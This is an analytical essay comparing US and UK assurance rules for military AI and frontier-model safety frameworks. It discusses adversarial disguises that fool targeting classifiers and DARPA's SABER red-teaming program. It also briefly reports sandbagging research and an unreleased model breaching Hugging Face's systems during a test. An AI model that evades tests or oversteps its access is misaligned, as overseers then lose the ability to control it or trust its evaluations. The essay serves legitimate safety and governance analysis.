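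This argument holds only if the opponent can see how the classifier responds and a disguise that works on a copy also works in the field. Both conditions are doubtful. *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), DARPA's invitation to researchers to join the program, warns that most demonstrations of such attacks took place in controlled settings, often with full access to the model and nearly perfect control of its input. On a battlefield, the light, weather, distance and viewing angle all vary, and the camera is usually moving. DARPA therefore treats the laboratory results as an upper limit on how well the attacks work, and leaves open whether they reach that limit in practice.

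A much weaker attack could still be useful. Suppose a disguise fools a classifier 90 percent of the time in the laboratory but works from only a fifth of the directions a munition might come from. Its success rate falls to 18 percent. If a munition passes ten such objects and the results are independent, the chance that at least one fools it is about 86 percent.

The shortage of battlefield evidence doesn't show that weapons are safe from deception. In 2019 Jason Matheny, founding director of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington, said that less than one percent of the money going into AI development addressed its security vulnerabilities (Strout, 2019, *The 3 major security threats to AI*). DARPA has since started a program on these vulnerabilities, but the agency still describes the operational security risks of battlefield AI as largely unknown.

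### The Zaporizhzhia strike

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian Molniya drone exploded in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, killing a 19-year-old student and two men. A New York Times investigation, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026), reports that operators had programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station. Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and forensic investigators say it then chose its exact target by itself, using visual recognition.

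The evidence is better for some parts of this account than for others.

| Claim | Evidence | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The drone carried a computer that could run AI | Investigators found Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputers in recovered drones, and Nvidia identified the model from photographs of two | The photographs show other drones, not the one that killed the three people |
| No operator was steering it | It had no antenna, and none of the six or so drones in its group sent radio signals | A drone that simply flies to stored coordinates needs no radio either |
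| It selected its target by visual recognition | Ukrainian officials say the unencrypted computer held terrain images and code that revealed which objects the drone would attack | The terrain images could be for navigation alone, so the claim depends on the officials' account of the code |
| Its target was a propane tank | The officials say the code covered such tanks | The drone hit a wall before it reached any target |

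Meduza's *NYT* (2026), which summarises the investigation, is the source for the point about the photographs. It notes that the investigation does not show the wreckage of the lethal drone. Russia has not publicly confirmed that the drone selected its own target, according to Outlook India (2026).

Kateryna Bondar of CSIS told the New York Times that this would be the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone with such a system. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) similarly limits the claim to deaths that Russia caused. The limit matters because Ukrainian drones reportedly killed Russian soldiers in autonomous mode as early as 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*.

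Tom's Hardware reports that the drone failed to clear an apartment building, struck a wall and exploded near people sheltering below, so the deaths don't seem to be a case of mistaken identity. The cause of the crash is unclear. The drone navigated by comparing its camera view with stored images, so its vision may have failed, but it may also have just flown too low. No public evidence indicates that anyone spoofed it. If it had worked perfectly, it would apparently have blown up fuel tanks at a petrol station, so a more accurate classifier wouldn't have made the attack harmless to civilians.

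The Pentagon might not classify such a drone as autonomous. An American program office could argue that it is semi-autonomous and needs no senior review, because the operator selected the petrol station, or the discrete group of tanks there, and the drone only chose where to hit it. The better classification may depend on whether the operator knew the tanks were there or just expected the drone to find something worth attacking.

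The city's defenders have responded by putting up plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse the drones' image recognition, Tom's Hardware reports. It is unclear how well this works. Some of the drones failed to explode, and their unencrypted computers gave the defenders useful information. An American munition that landed intact could give an enemy the same advantage, so the directive's requirement for protection against tampering is relevant to deception as well as theft.

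### Who has to produce evidence on deception

The Department of Defense's 2023 directive requires testing to give sufficient confidence that a weapon will work "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". The military services must also design AI that is resilient "against adversarial attacks and spoofing" (spoofing means feeding a system false signals). Both requirements cover autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons.

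The directive divides the work among several offices.

| Who | Duty | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| The service or agency developing the weapon | Design AI that resists deception, and test the weapon realistically | "Sufficient confidence", with AI that is robust "according to design requirements" |
| Under secretary for research and engineering | Oversee standards for developmental testing and work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability | No number in the directive |
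| Director of operational test and evaluation | Evaluate the weapons it oversees in realistic conditions, including potential enemy action | "Sufficient confidence" that failures are minimised |
| Senior officials, if the weapon needs their review | Verify the test plans before development and the test results before fielding | A standard consistent with the potential consequences of an unintended engagement or outside interference |

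The service therefore has to produce the evidence, but the directive doesn't set a limit on how often a weapon may be deceived. The words "realistic and practicable" are also open to interpretation. A program office might test against dummy tanks but not against disguises that the enemy could design only with a copy of the classifier. Leaving those out is reasonable if the enemy is unlikely to get a copy, but hard to defend if the service expects to lose intact munitions over enemy territory.

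Under MIL-STD-882E, a disguised civilian vehicle can count as a hazard, but the standard doesn't supply the hazard's probability, which depends on what the enemy decides to do. Suppose a munition makes a mistaken attack once in 10,000 launches without any deception. The hazard's probability is remote, and its risk is serious. If an enemy then disguises civilian vehicles on one launch in 100, and the disguise causes a mistaken attack one time in five, the rate rises to about one in 480. Although the munition hasn't changed, the probability is now occasional and the risk is high.

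Safety engineers have no special ability to predict the "one flight in 100" figure, and the enemy may raise it after seeing that the disguise works. Even at the strictest index, the standard's software tables don't require any of the safety testing to involve an opponent.

Enemy deception becomes a safety problem when it causes a weapon to hit a false target such as a bus. Weapon designers have traditionally treated countermeasures as a matter of effectiveness. That is reasonable when a missile chases a decoy flare and explodes in empty air, because the enemy escapes but there is no accident. A program that treats all deception this way may record a strike on a bus only as a miss, and not as an accident.

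The directive requires cybersecurity and repeated cyber testing to check that a weapon can survive "in contested cyberspace". Such testing should help against an intruder who alters the training images or steals a copy of the classifier. But someone can fool the classifier by changing a vehicle's appearance, without breaking into anything. The munition can then attack the wrong object even though the camera took an accurate picture and the software ran as written.

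Both the security and safety teams can therefore miss a deception of this kind. The security team may find no intrusion and the safety team no malfunction, while the autonomy rules require resilience without defining how much. The Department of Defense recommends adversarial testing in its 2025 guidebook, but the guidebook is advisory. A program could close most of the gap by making one team responsible for all forms of deception and adding a numerical limit on mistaken attacks under deception to the design requirements. Testers could then use that limit when they assess robustness under the directive.

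### Red teams for battlefield AI

A red team is a group of experts who attack a system to find its weaknesses before a real opponent does. The Pentagon has well-established procedures for red teams that test cybersecurity, but DARPA says the same isn't true for AI. Its SABER program (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) is meant to build an AI red team whose tools and methods others can copy.

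Nathaniel Bastian, who manages the program, argues that earlier work focused too much on the AI model. In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, he lists other places an enemy could interfere, including the surroundings, sensors, data flow and communication links. An attacker could also combine methods, for example by stealing a classifier electronically and using it to design a physical disguise.

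SABER is due to last 24 months and include two nine-month exercises, each with four week-long experiments. In the first exercise, the red team tries to slow down a self-driving ground vehicle. In the second, it tries to make drones fail at missions such as reconnaissance or strikes. The team gets no passwords or copies of the model in advance, but DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) says that organisers will provide different amounts of information to find out how much an attacker's access matters. The team must also consider effects on several sensors, which is a fairer test of a weapon that checks its camera against a heat sensor.

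DARPA scores the results with a formula:

ARTE = 1 / (θ_P P + θ_T T + θ_C C)

ARTE stands for AI Red Team Effectiveness. P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance, so a lower P means a more damaging attack. T and C are the time and cost of the attack, each scaled from 0 to 1, and the θ terms are weights that reflect the exercise's priorities. DARPA expects the ARTE score to rise 40 percent above its starting level by the last experiment of each exercise.

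This is a sensible way to compare attacks, but it doesn't measure whether a weapon is safe. Suppose the three weights are each one third, the system keeps 80 percent of its performance, and T and C are both 0.5. The score is about 1.67, and a 40 percent increase would bring it to about 2.33. The red team could reach that score by cutting the system's performance to about 29 percent of normal with the same time and cost, or by roughly halving the time and cost without reducing performance further. A weapon program couldn't determine from either result whether it has passed.

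Mission success is also a rough measure for a weapon, because it counts a munition that aborts its attack and one that kills civilians on a bus as the same failure. The exercises would need to record those outcomes separately to be much help to a safety engineer. They also exclude generative AI, so they won't cover software that uses a language model to recommend targets.

No results from the exercises have turned up in public. *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (Military & Aerospace Electronics, February 2026) reported that BAE Systems, a defence company, had won a $3.9 million SABER contract. If the 24 months began that month, the drone exercise won't start until about March 2027. Bastian names the Pentagon's operational test office as one of the program's partners, so the methods could enter weapon testing through that office, although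 it has shrunk.

A weapon program could adapt the approach by fixing the attackers' resources and setting a limit on how often the weapon may be fooled. For example, it might give an independent red team three months, a set budget and one intact munition, as if the enemy had captured it. The munition would pass if no more than a set share of the team's disguises led to an attack on a civilian vehicle. Testers would have to count different disguises, since 300 flights past the same one reveal little about the next. A pass would apply only to attackers with similar skills and resources. If the enemy later found a better method, the service would have to repeat the test, and the change in expected countermeasures could also require the senior officials to review the weapon again.

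## How the United Kingdom assures defence AI

Britain has one policy for nearly all its military AI, whether or not the AI is part of a weapon. The policy, the Ministry of Defence's Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936), *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), applies to an image classifier on a loitering munition and to the same classifier on an unarmed surveillance drone, which the US directive on autonomous weapons does not cover.

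Part 1 of JSP 936 uses "must" for what staff are required to do and "should" for what is recommended. Its cover note softens the requirements by describing the policy as in many ways an "aiming point or ideal end state", since many of the supporting tools don't exist yet. Teams that can't yet meet a requirement should understand the risk and plan how to comply.

### What the policy covers

The ministry describes AI loosely as machines that perform tasks normally requiring human intelligence, especially if they learn those tasks from data. Its examples include object recognition for surveillance, software that suggests courses of action to commanders, and language models that help with personnel work. The policy does not cover search engines, predictive text on phones or low-risk office tools. The rules apply from the earliest research until disposal, whereas the US senior review starts at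 formal development.

JSP 936 doesn't list acceptable or prohibited systems, because the ministry holds that compliance depends on how a system does something, not what it does. The policy describes autonomous systems in general but doesn't define an autonomous weapon. A House of Lords committee asked for a definition in December 2023, according to Computer Weekly's *Government insists it is acting ‘responsibly’ on military AI*. Because the policy has no such definition, a British project can't avoid scrutiny by calling its munition semi-autonomous, but outsiders have no simple test for which weapons need senior approval.

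The policy's five ethical principles are human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. They resemble the Pentagon's, but human-centricity usefully requires teams to identify everyone the AI could affect, including civilians and the targets of military action, and assess the effects on each group. A team working on a munition therefore has to consider the driver of a civilian truck, even if the team thinks a mistaken attack isn't a safety matter.

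### Who rates the risk and who approves it

Each of the ministry's main budget-holding organisations, such as the Army, must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who must make sure that every AI project in the organisation has proper assurance. The organisation's board must also send an annual statement of AI ethical assurance to the second permanent under-secretary, one of the ministry's top civil servants. Large or ethically risky projects should have an ethics manager and an independent check, but neither is compulsory.

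Project teams assess the ethical risks at the start and give each use of AI an overall rating based on the likelihood and impact of harm. The rating determines who must approve the project.

| Ethical risk rating | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The second permanent under-secretary, or ministers in exceptional cases |
| Major | A ministry-wide body, such as the committees that oversee military requirements and investments |
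| Moderate or minor | The organisation running the project, which can delegate the decision |

Under the policy, AI "in kinetic effects", which would include a munition's targeting classifier, merits "special attention". But the policy doesn't clearly require every such project to be referred to the ministry's AI policy unit. It requires referral where the ethical risk "warrants top-level departmental ownership", so a munition with a moderate rating could arguably stay within the Army.

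The rating is also based on residual risk, which the policy defines as the risk that remains if the safeguards are in place and working as intended. Suppose a classifier would cause a mistaken attack on one flight in 100, and a separate heat sensor is meant to stop 99 percent of those attacks. The residual rate would be one flight in 10,000. If the sensor stops only 90 percent, the actual rate is one in 1,000, ten times the rate assumed by a team that relied on the design figure.

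There is a reasonable case for using residual risk, because it is closer to what people will actually face and a rating that ignored safeguards might send almost every weapon to ministers. But the project then relies on its safeguards when deciding how senior a person should check them. The US guide to software safety avoids part of this problem by rating severity as if no safeguard worked.

Part 2 of the ministry's policy contains the detailed method for rating ethical risk. In July 2025, *Supporting Resources*, a page for an AI ethics tool developed with the ministry's research laboratory, listed Part 2 as unavailable to the general public. Outsiders can therefore see who approves a "major" risk but not how a team decides that a risk is major.

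### The safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Defence Standard 00-056 requires one for British defence systems, and its companion, Defence Standard 00-055, covers software. JSP 936 connects to both standards by requiring teams to analyse the safety risks of AI and include them in the system's wider safety case.

For a loitering munition, the main claim might be that it is safe enough for attacks on armoured vehicles in open desert in daylight. The team could support this with four narrower claims:

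1. The munition can't dive outside its permitted area. Code analysis and flight tests support this.
2. Inside the area, the classifier rarely mistakes a civilian vehicle for a target. The evidence is its error rates on pictures that the developers never saw.
3. The heat sensor stops most of the remaining mistakes. Testers have tried it on objects that fooled the classifier.
4. Troops will recognise when conditions no longer match the tests. Trials with ordinary operators support this.

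Reviewers can challenge any of these steps. If the pictures for the second claim show only desert, the argument doesn't cover farmland, no matter how many tests the munition has passed. MIL-STD-882E starts from a table that sets the required software work, and a contractor can finish all of it without explaining why the results make the weapon safe. The safety case is the better method for a learned function because it requires the team to connect the evidence to the claim.

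A safety case also has a weakness, because the people who write it want it to succeed and choose which claims to make. The ministry states that JSP 936 "will not provide a dependability scale" and requires only that confidence in a system match the reliance placed on it. A reviewer who thinks the evidence is weak therefore has no fixed minimum to cite from the policy. The US table partly avoids this problem, since an American reviewer can at least point to a missing code review.

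JSP 936 sets some minimum requirements for machine learning that MIL-STD-882E lacks. It acknowledges that engineers often can't trace a high-level requirement down to the details of a learned function. They must instead show that the training algorithm and the data requirements together meet the requirement's intent. Training, testing and final verification must each use separate data, and a separate team uses the verification data to check the result.

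Teams must also define an operational design domain, the conditions in which the AI is meant to work. They must test the AI across that domain and at its edges, and demonstrate that it behaves safely outside it. For example, they might have to show that a munition designed for the desert breaks off its attack over farmland. This requirement is stricter than the US directive's test of robustness "according to design requirements", although no team could demonstrate safe behaviour in every condition outside the domain.

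When AI replaces people or older equipment, a team may be able to argue that the AI performs at least as well overall. But a system with a lower error rate can still make more mistakes if it handles more cases. For example, human operators might mistake one civilian truck in 200 for a target, and a classifier one in 250. If the operators examined 1,000 civilian trucks a month and the classifier examines 10,000, mistakes rise from five a month to 40.

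### The British legal review

The United Kingdom, unlike the United States, is a party to Additional Protocol I, so it must review new weapons under Article 36. JSP 936 requires projects to seek legal advice through the ministry's existing channels, at the start and at relevant later stages, but doesn't create a separate weapons review.

The policy requires teams to analyse which functions people perform and which the AI performs in every mode, and to use the results to support both safety cases and legal reviews. A lawyer could learn from this analysis whether anyone can still stop the munition after launch. But the policy doesn't expressly require the team to give the lawyer the classifier's error rates for each kind of terrain.

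### The same munition in both countries

The next table follows a loitering munition that picks its own targets with a learned classifier.

| Step | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Early research | No senior review | The team assesses ethical risk and seeks legal advice |
| Finding out who must approve | The munition selects its own targets, so it needs senior review | The project's risk rating determines the level of approval |
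| Development | The strictest software index sets the required analysis and testing | Hazard analysis covers failures in the data, and the team gathers evidence for a safety case |
| Before use | Safety boards advise, officials accept the remaining risks, lawyers finish their review, and three senior officials approve | The team completes the safety case and legal review, and the Responsible AI Senior Officer of the receiving organisation accepts the risk of use |
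| Retraining | Testing, with another senior review if the change is substantial enough | Tests of old and new behaviour, with another ethical assessment if the risk profile may have changed |
| Move from desert to farmland | Monitoring may lead to more tests | The munition is outside its approved domain, so the team must reassess human control and responsibility |
| What the public can learn | The review criteria, but not which weapons officials have reviewed | The approval levels, but not the full rating method or a project's rating |

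The American requirement for senior review is harder to manipulate. Three senior officials must approve the munition even if its developers think the risk is tiny, whereas a British team that is optimistic about its safeguards might never need approval from outside its own service. But if the British team rates the risk as severe, the decision can go to an elected minister, while the US officials are all appointed.

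The British rules are clearer about the farmland case. Operators and risk owners must know the domain the munition is approved for, and someone must monitor whether it stays within that domain. JSP 936 also requires the organisation receiving the AI to accept its risk, so the developers aren't solely responsible.

If developers retrain the classifier to recognise tanks covered in tyres, British testers must check that it still recognises ordinary tanks, because retraining can make a network lose abilities it already had. They must also look for other unwanted effects, which should include new errors in classifying civilian vehicles. The person who owns the risk must understand the model's known weaknesses before anyone reuses it.

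It is less clear whether the retrained munition needs approval again. The ethical assessment must be repeated when "material changes to scope or outputs" suggest a different overall risk. Retraining is meant to change a classifier's outputs, so this wording fits retraining better than the American wording about substantially different algorithms. The team still has to decide which changes are material, probably before it has all the test results.

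If Britain bought the munition after American approval, the Responsible AI Senior Officer, or someone with delegated authority, would still have to be satisfied that the foreign AI and its data met British policy.

### Whether one policy closes the gaps

JSP 936 solves the problem of scope fairly well. Software that recommends targets to a headquarters can fall outside both US tracks, but in Britain it needs an ethical risk rating, a hazard analysis and monitoring. The team should also identify what other information the operator has, to judge how much the AI influences the decision.

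The policy is less successful at connecting ethics to safety. The ethical rating determines who approves the project, while the safety case covers whether the system is safe enough, and JSP 936 doesn't require the two to be consistent. A munition could have a safety case that lists serious doubts about its heat sensor and an ethical rating based on the assumption that the sensor works. A good ethics manager would notice the conflict, especially if the same person also manages safety, as the policy allows. The ministry could fix this by requiring the rating to be based only on performance demonstrated in the safety case.

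Assurance also depends heavily on the people doing it. In 2024 the ministry had no set competency profiles for AI roles. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026) recommends giving the ministry enough expertise to judge the AI it buys and developing a market for independent assurance. The Defence AI Centre published a practitioner's handbook in 2026 to support JSP 936, but the law firm Burges Salmon reports that the handbook's part on law and ethics was still unfinished.

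There is some public evidence that the ministry is applying the policy. In May 2024, the Army and the agency that buys submarines were already among the first to use it, according to the Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 24 May 2024* (2024). UK Defence Journal's *MOD publishes report on responsible military AI* cites a later progress report, which states that each major organisation has appointed its senior officer. These appointments show that the structure exists, but not that it has changed or stopped a weapon. No public count of ratings, or of projects sent to ministers, has been found.

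The pressure for speed has grown. The ministry's Digital Targeting Web, announced in May 2025, is meant to connect sensors, decision-makers and weapons across the forces. One of its principles is that assurance, law, ethics and security "must accelerate tempo, not constrain it". According to UK Defence Journal, a report based on interviews with British policymakers and industry experts objects that safeguards inherently slow things down. A check that finds a fault does cause delay, because someone then has to fix it, but early testing can save time by finding the fault before the design is finished.

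In June 2026 the head of the armed forces announced a Rapid AI Delivery Task Force (Ministry of Defence, *Chief of Defence Staff Speech at London Tech Week*, 2026). By October, *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026) had called for mandatory testing and more transparency. JSP 936 already requires a good deal of testing, so publishing more about the results may be the more useful of the two proposals.

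### Whether Britain will let AI choose targets

At the end of May 2026, the Financial Times' *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval* reported that ministers were re-examining whether people must always choose the targets of lethal weapons. Al Carns, then armed forces minister, said a human must be in the loop but that "you must have the ability to take the human out of the loop" when required. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) said ministers were considering ending the requirement that people choose targets.

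The written policy is looser than these reports imply. Since 2022 the UK has promised "context-appropriate human involvement" in selecting and attacking targets, which doesn't clearly require a person to pick each target. JSP 936 requires this involvement to achieve "meaningful human control", but it also accepts limits on area, time and function as ways to constrain AI. A commander who sets those limits and launches a munition could arguably be exercising the required control, much as the commander could be exercising human judgment under the Pentagon's account.

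This may be why Carns, according to in.gr's *Το αμφιλεγόμενο σχέδιο του βρετανικού στρατού για την τεχνητή νοημοσύνη* (2026), said his view didn't contradict official policy. He added that some British missile systems could already find and attack targets with limited human intervention. Critics see the same flexibility as a fault. The campaign group Drone Wars UK has called the ministry's claims about AI weapons "vague to the point of meaninglessness", according to Computer Weekly.

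The government has changed since Carns spoke. Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister over the summer, and Wes Streeting became the third defence secretary in a few months, according to Drone Wars UK's *UK Military Drone and AI Programmes* (2026). No public decision to drop human involvement is known. UA.News' *UK backs UN work on autonomous weapons document* reports that Luke Pollard, a defence minister, told Parliament that weapons which detect, select and engage targets must have human involvement. Britain previously treated existing law as sufficient, but it has now joined a consensus at the United Nations on preparing an instrument on such weapons. The countries involved have not yet recommended whether it should be legally binding.

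JSP 936 is due for revision because the ministry promised to review it at least every two years and the latest known version dates from November 2024. Even without revising it, the ministry could let AI choose more targets by deciding that human involvement before launch is enough in more situations.

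## The senior review as a model for reviewing frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. A munition's classifier only sorts pictures, but a frontier model can write code, answer questions about biology and operate other software. Some people want to require extra approval for such a model once it can do something dangerous. They face much the same design questions as the Pentagon did with autonomous weapons, including what should trigger the review, who should sign, and when an approval lapses.

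DoD Directive 3000.09 can only suggest ways to review frontier AI. It covers weapons and excludes cyberspace capabilities, so the senior review wouldn't apply to a model that breaks into computers, even if the military used it for attacks. There is also little public evidence of how the review works, so any lessons have to come from its design.

### How two developers set their thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas in which the company thinks a model could cause severe harm: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI. Severe harm means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model reaches the High threshold if it significantly increases an existing danger, and the Critical threshold if it creates a new kind of danger. Models that reach High need sufficient safeguards before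 release, and those that reach Critical also need them during development.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, for AI that could carry out sabotage in high-stakes settings, and for automated research. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which applied until February 2026, was firmer. It publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. Version 3 separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research organisation GovAI considers honesty about such constraints better than commitments that a company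 won't keep.

The next table compares these policies with the senior review. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" approve regular risk reports. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, also has a role.

| Part | Directive 3000.09 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The weapon can select and engage targets by itself | The model may have reached a capability threshold | A risk report every three to six months, with extra analysis for significantly more capable models |
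| Exemptions | Four, based on the weapon and its use | Usually, models derived from one below High | Internal models that add no significantly greater risk |
| Before development | Three officials approve | Safeguards during development if the model is Critical | The scaling officer approves relevant decisions |
| Before release | Three officials approve again | An internal safety group recommends, and company leaders decide | The scaling officer approves relevant decisions |
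| After a change | New review if the weapon differs substantially | New assessment if the old reports no longer reasonably apply | New analysis if a released model is significantly more capable |
| Waiver | The deputy secretary, for urgent military need | Weaker safeguards if a rival releases a comparable model without them | The board and the trust must approve if the case relies heavily on rivals' risks |
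| Publicity | Public criteria, undisclosed results | Test results and reasons, with redactions | Risk reports, with redactions |

The developers are more open than the Pentagon, at least on paper. OpenAI's nearest equivalent to a waiver, which lets it relax a safeguard in response to a rival's release, also has conditions that the directive lacks. The company must publicly acknowledge the change, find that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more protective than the rival. But a rival's behaviour is a worrying reason to relax a safeguard, because several companies could use one another's releases to justify their own.

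### The approval of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released Astra, the first model it rated Critical, 27 days after finding that the model might have Critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) dates that finding to 7 August 2026. The company confirmed the rating on 1 September and, in the same announcement, judged its safeguards sufficient for release. It launched the model with its *Safety overview* (2026) on 3 September.

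OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100 percent on a test of exploiting known software flaws. Those flaws may have been in its training data, so OpenAI built another test from 20 recent flaws in a browser component. Astra discovered two previously unknown flaws during that test. In a separate expert assessment, it built an attack that escaped a browser's protections and ran commands on the computer.

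The Preparedness Framework required OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until the company had specified adequate safeguards and security controls. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and held back its largest run until 28 August, but it continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. It had also expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. On 18 August it was still rewriting it, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

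OpenAI could reply, on a fair reading of the rule, that Astra wasn't officially Critical until September, by which time the company had specified the safeguards. But that means OpenAI itself wrote the standard, tested the model against it and approved the result within four weeks. The decision may still have been right. Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in tests designed to get around its restrictions, up from 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI initially limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers.

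### What carries over

The most useful feature of the senior review is that it starts before anyone has shown that a particular weapon is dangerous. A capability threshold can work similarly if doubt is enough to trigger it. OpenAI came close to this in August, when it tightened its controls on Astra because it couldn't rule out the Critical level. A rule requiring stricter treatment in every such case would reduce the incentive to keep testing until a reassuring result appears.

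Naming the people who approve a model is also worth copying. If a released model causes a disaster, investigators should be able to find out who judged the safeguards sufficient and what evidence they had. Anthropic's policy does this fairly well by assigning approval of its risk reports to two named posts.

Requiring new approval after a change makes at least as much sense for an AI model as for a weapon. Here the Pentagon could learn from OpenAI, whose framework gives examples of changes that need a new assessment, such as letting customers train the model further, releasing its weights, or an update with an unexpectedly large gain in capability. The directive's word "substantially" gives a program office much less help in deciding whether a retrained classifier needs another review.

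The timing of the first approval applies less well to frontier AI. According to Breaking Defense, the senior review does not cover early research, even field experiments. If AI developers copied that rule, they could exempt a whole training run by calling it research. Yet in July, an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. The first check on a frontier model therefore has to come before developers give it tools or network access, even for an experiment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, treats research, internal use and public release as separate stages, each with its own safeguards.

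### A capability has to be measured

A program office decides whether a munition will select its own targets and can record that decision before building anything. Nobody can specify a frontier model's capabilities that exactly in advance, so developers have to test for them after at least some of the training, and the tests can miss some of them.

Suppose a model fails all 20 tasks in a test of breaking into well-protected systems. If the tasks are independent and typical, the 95 percent upper bound on its success rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or about 14 percent. At that rate, an attacker using the model on ten similar targets would have about a 78 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Better tools could raise the rate further, so OpenAI treats any single measurement as a lower bound on what a model may do in use. The company also studies "sandbagging", in which a model performs differently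 in a test than it would in real conditions.

Failing to find a capability is therefore weak evidence that a model is below a threshold. In a February 2026 note on its Opus 4.6 model, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it was becoming harder to confidently rule out one of its research thresholds, and that doing so required more subjective assessments than it would like. The definitions of the thresholds are also unsettled. Anthropic revised or clarified a threshold three times between April and July 2026, while the Pentagon's directive went more than ten years before its first real revision.

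OpenAI has suggested a simpler measure. According to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* (2026), the company proposed on 30 November that developers demonstrate adequate safeguards before they cross each new capability threshold. It considers perplexity the closest thing to a model's IQ. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text:

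perplexity = e^(−(1/N) Σ ln p_i),

where p_i is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next, and N is the number of words. A model that gave every correct word a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, and a better model would have a lower figure.

Developers can track perplexity throughout training, so it could trigger a review early. But perplexity depends on the text they choose, and predicting ordinary prose well doesn't show whether a model can break into a browser. OpenAI accepts that intelligence scores don't guarantee control.

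### A general model has no target set

Officials who review a munition can ask what it will attack, where, and what else will be nearby. The developer of a general-purpose model can't describe every use in advance, because one user might ask the model to repair a hospital's software and another might ask it to attack that software.

Restricting access partly solves this. If a developer gives a model's cyber functions only to vetted security teams, reviewers can ask who those teams are and what systems they will test, which isn't possible for a public release to millions of people.

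The directive's exemptions for defensive weapons would also transfer badly to frontier AI. A Phalanx gun that protects a ship can't easily be used to attack a distant city, but a security team that uses a model to find a flaw in its own software has learned how to attack everyone else who runs that software. Who uses a cyber tool and how they protect its output matter more than whether its stated purpose is defensive.

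### Who approves the model

Under both company policies, the developer approves its own model. The Pentagon's senior review is also internal, since its signatories work for the department that wants the weapon. However, they are outside the program office, and they don't risk losing customers by delaying a weapon, as a company's leaders do by delaying a release.

Leaders can still decide against their commercial interest. RBC-Ukraine reports that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most powerful models in September to concentrate on safety. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November, names four outside organisations that will evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Their work should produce better evidence, but under the Preparedness Framework OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision.

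Anthropic requires an outside review of a risk report only if the trust asks for one, or if the report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the public version leaves out important information. The reviewer can publish disagreements but can't block a release.

### Triggers in law

Laws on frontier AI already use the amount of training computation as a trigger, which developers can check before training. As adopted in 2024, the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, from 2025, sets its threshold at 10^26. Training computation is commonly estimated as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. A model with 400 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, would take about 3.6 × 10^25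 calculations, which is above the EU's threshold but below California's.

This is the closest legal equivalent to the directive's trigger, since a developer can calculate the figure from the plan. It is a rough guide to danger, though, because better training methods can produce a more capable model with less computation.

Neither law requires named officials to sign off before release. They mainly require developers to assess risks, disclose information and report serious incidents. GovAI notes that companies' own frameworks served as a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the EU. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets the Californian and European rules, includes a "systemic risk acceptance determination". That sounds more like risk acceptance under MIL-STD-882E than like the senior review, except that the developer accepts a risk to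 the public.

State laws that require audits would add an outside check, but the value of that check depends on what the auditor examines. Anthropic already plans to commission a roughly annual review of whether it followed its main procedures, but that review doesn't cover substantive outcomes. A developer that carefully followed a weak policy could do well in a legally required audit with the same scope.

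### The case for hazard-based rigor

MIL-STD-882E may be a better template than the directive because it rates a function within a particular system, and the same AI model can be harmless in one product and dangerous in another. The table applies the standard's software categories to four uses of one AI model, assuming that the worst mishap in the first three could kill someone.

| Use of the model | Control category | Software criticality index |
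|---|---|---|
| Changes a chemical plant's settings, and nothing can intervene in time | 1 | 1 |
| Changes the settings, but an independent system has time to reverse them | 2 | 1 |
| Proposes changes that an engineer must carry out, with redundant independent safeguards | 3 | 2 |
| Writes the plant's staff newsletter, with no access to its controls | 5 | 5 |

A capability threshold would treat all four uses alike, although the newsletter needs no safety testing and the first use needs a great deal. Hazard analysis could also identify a model that falls below every threshold but controls something dangerous.

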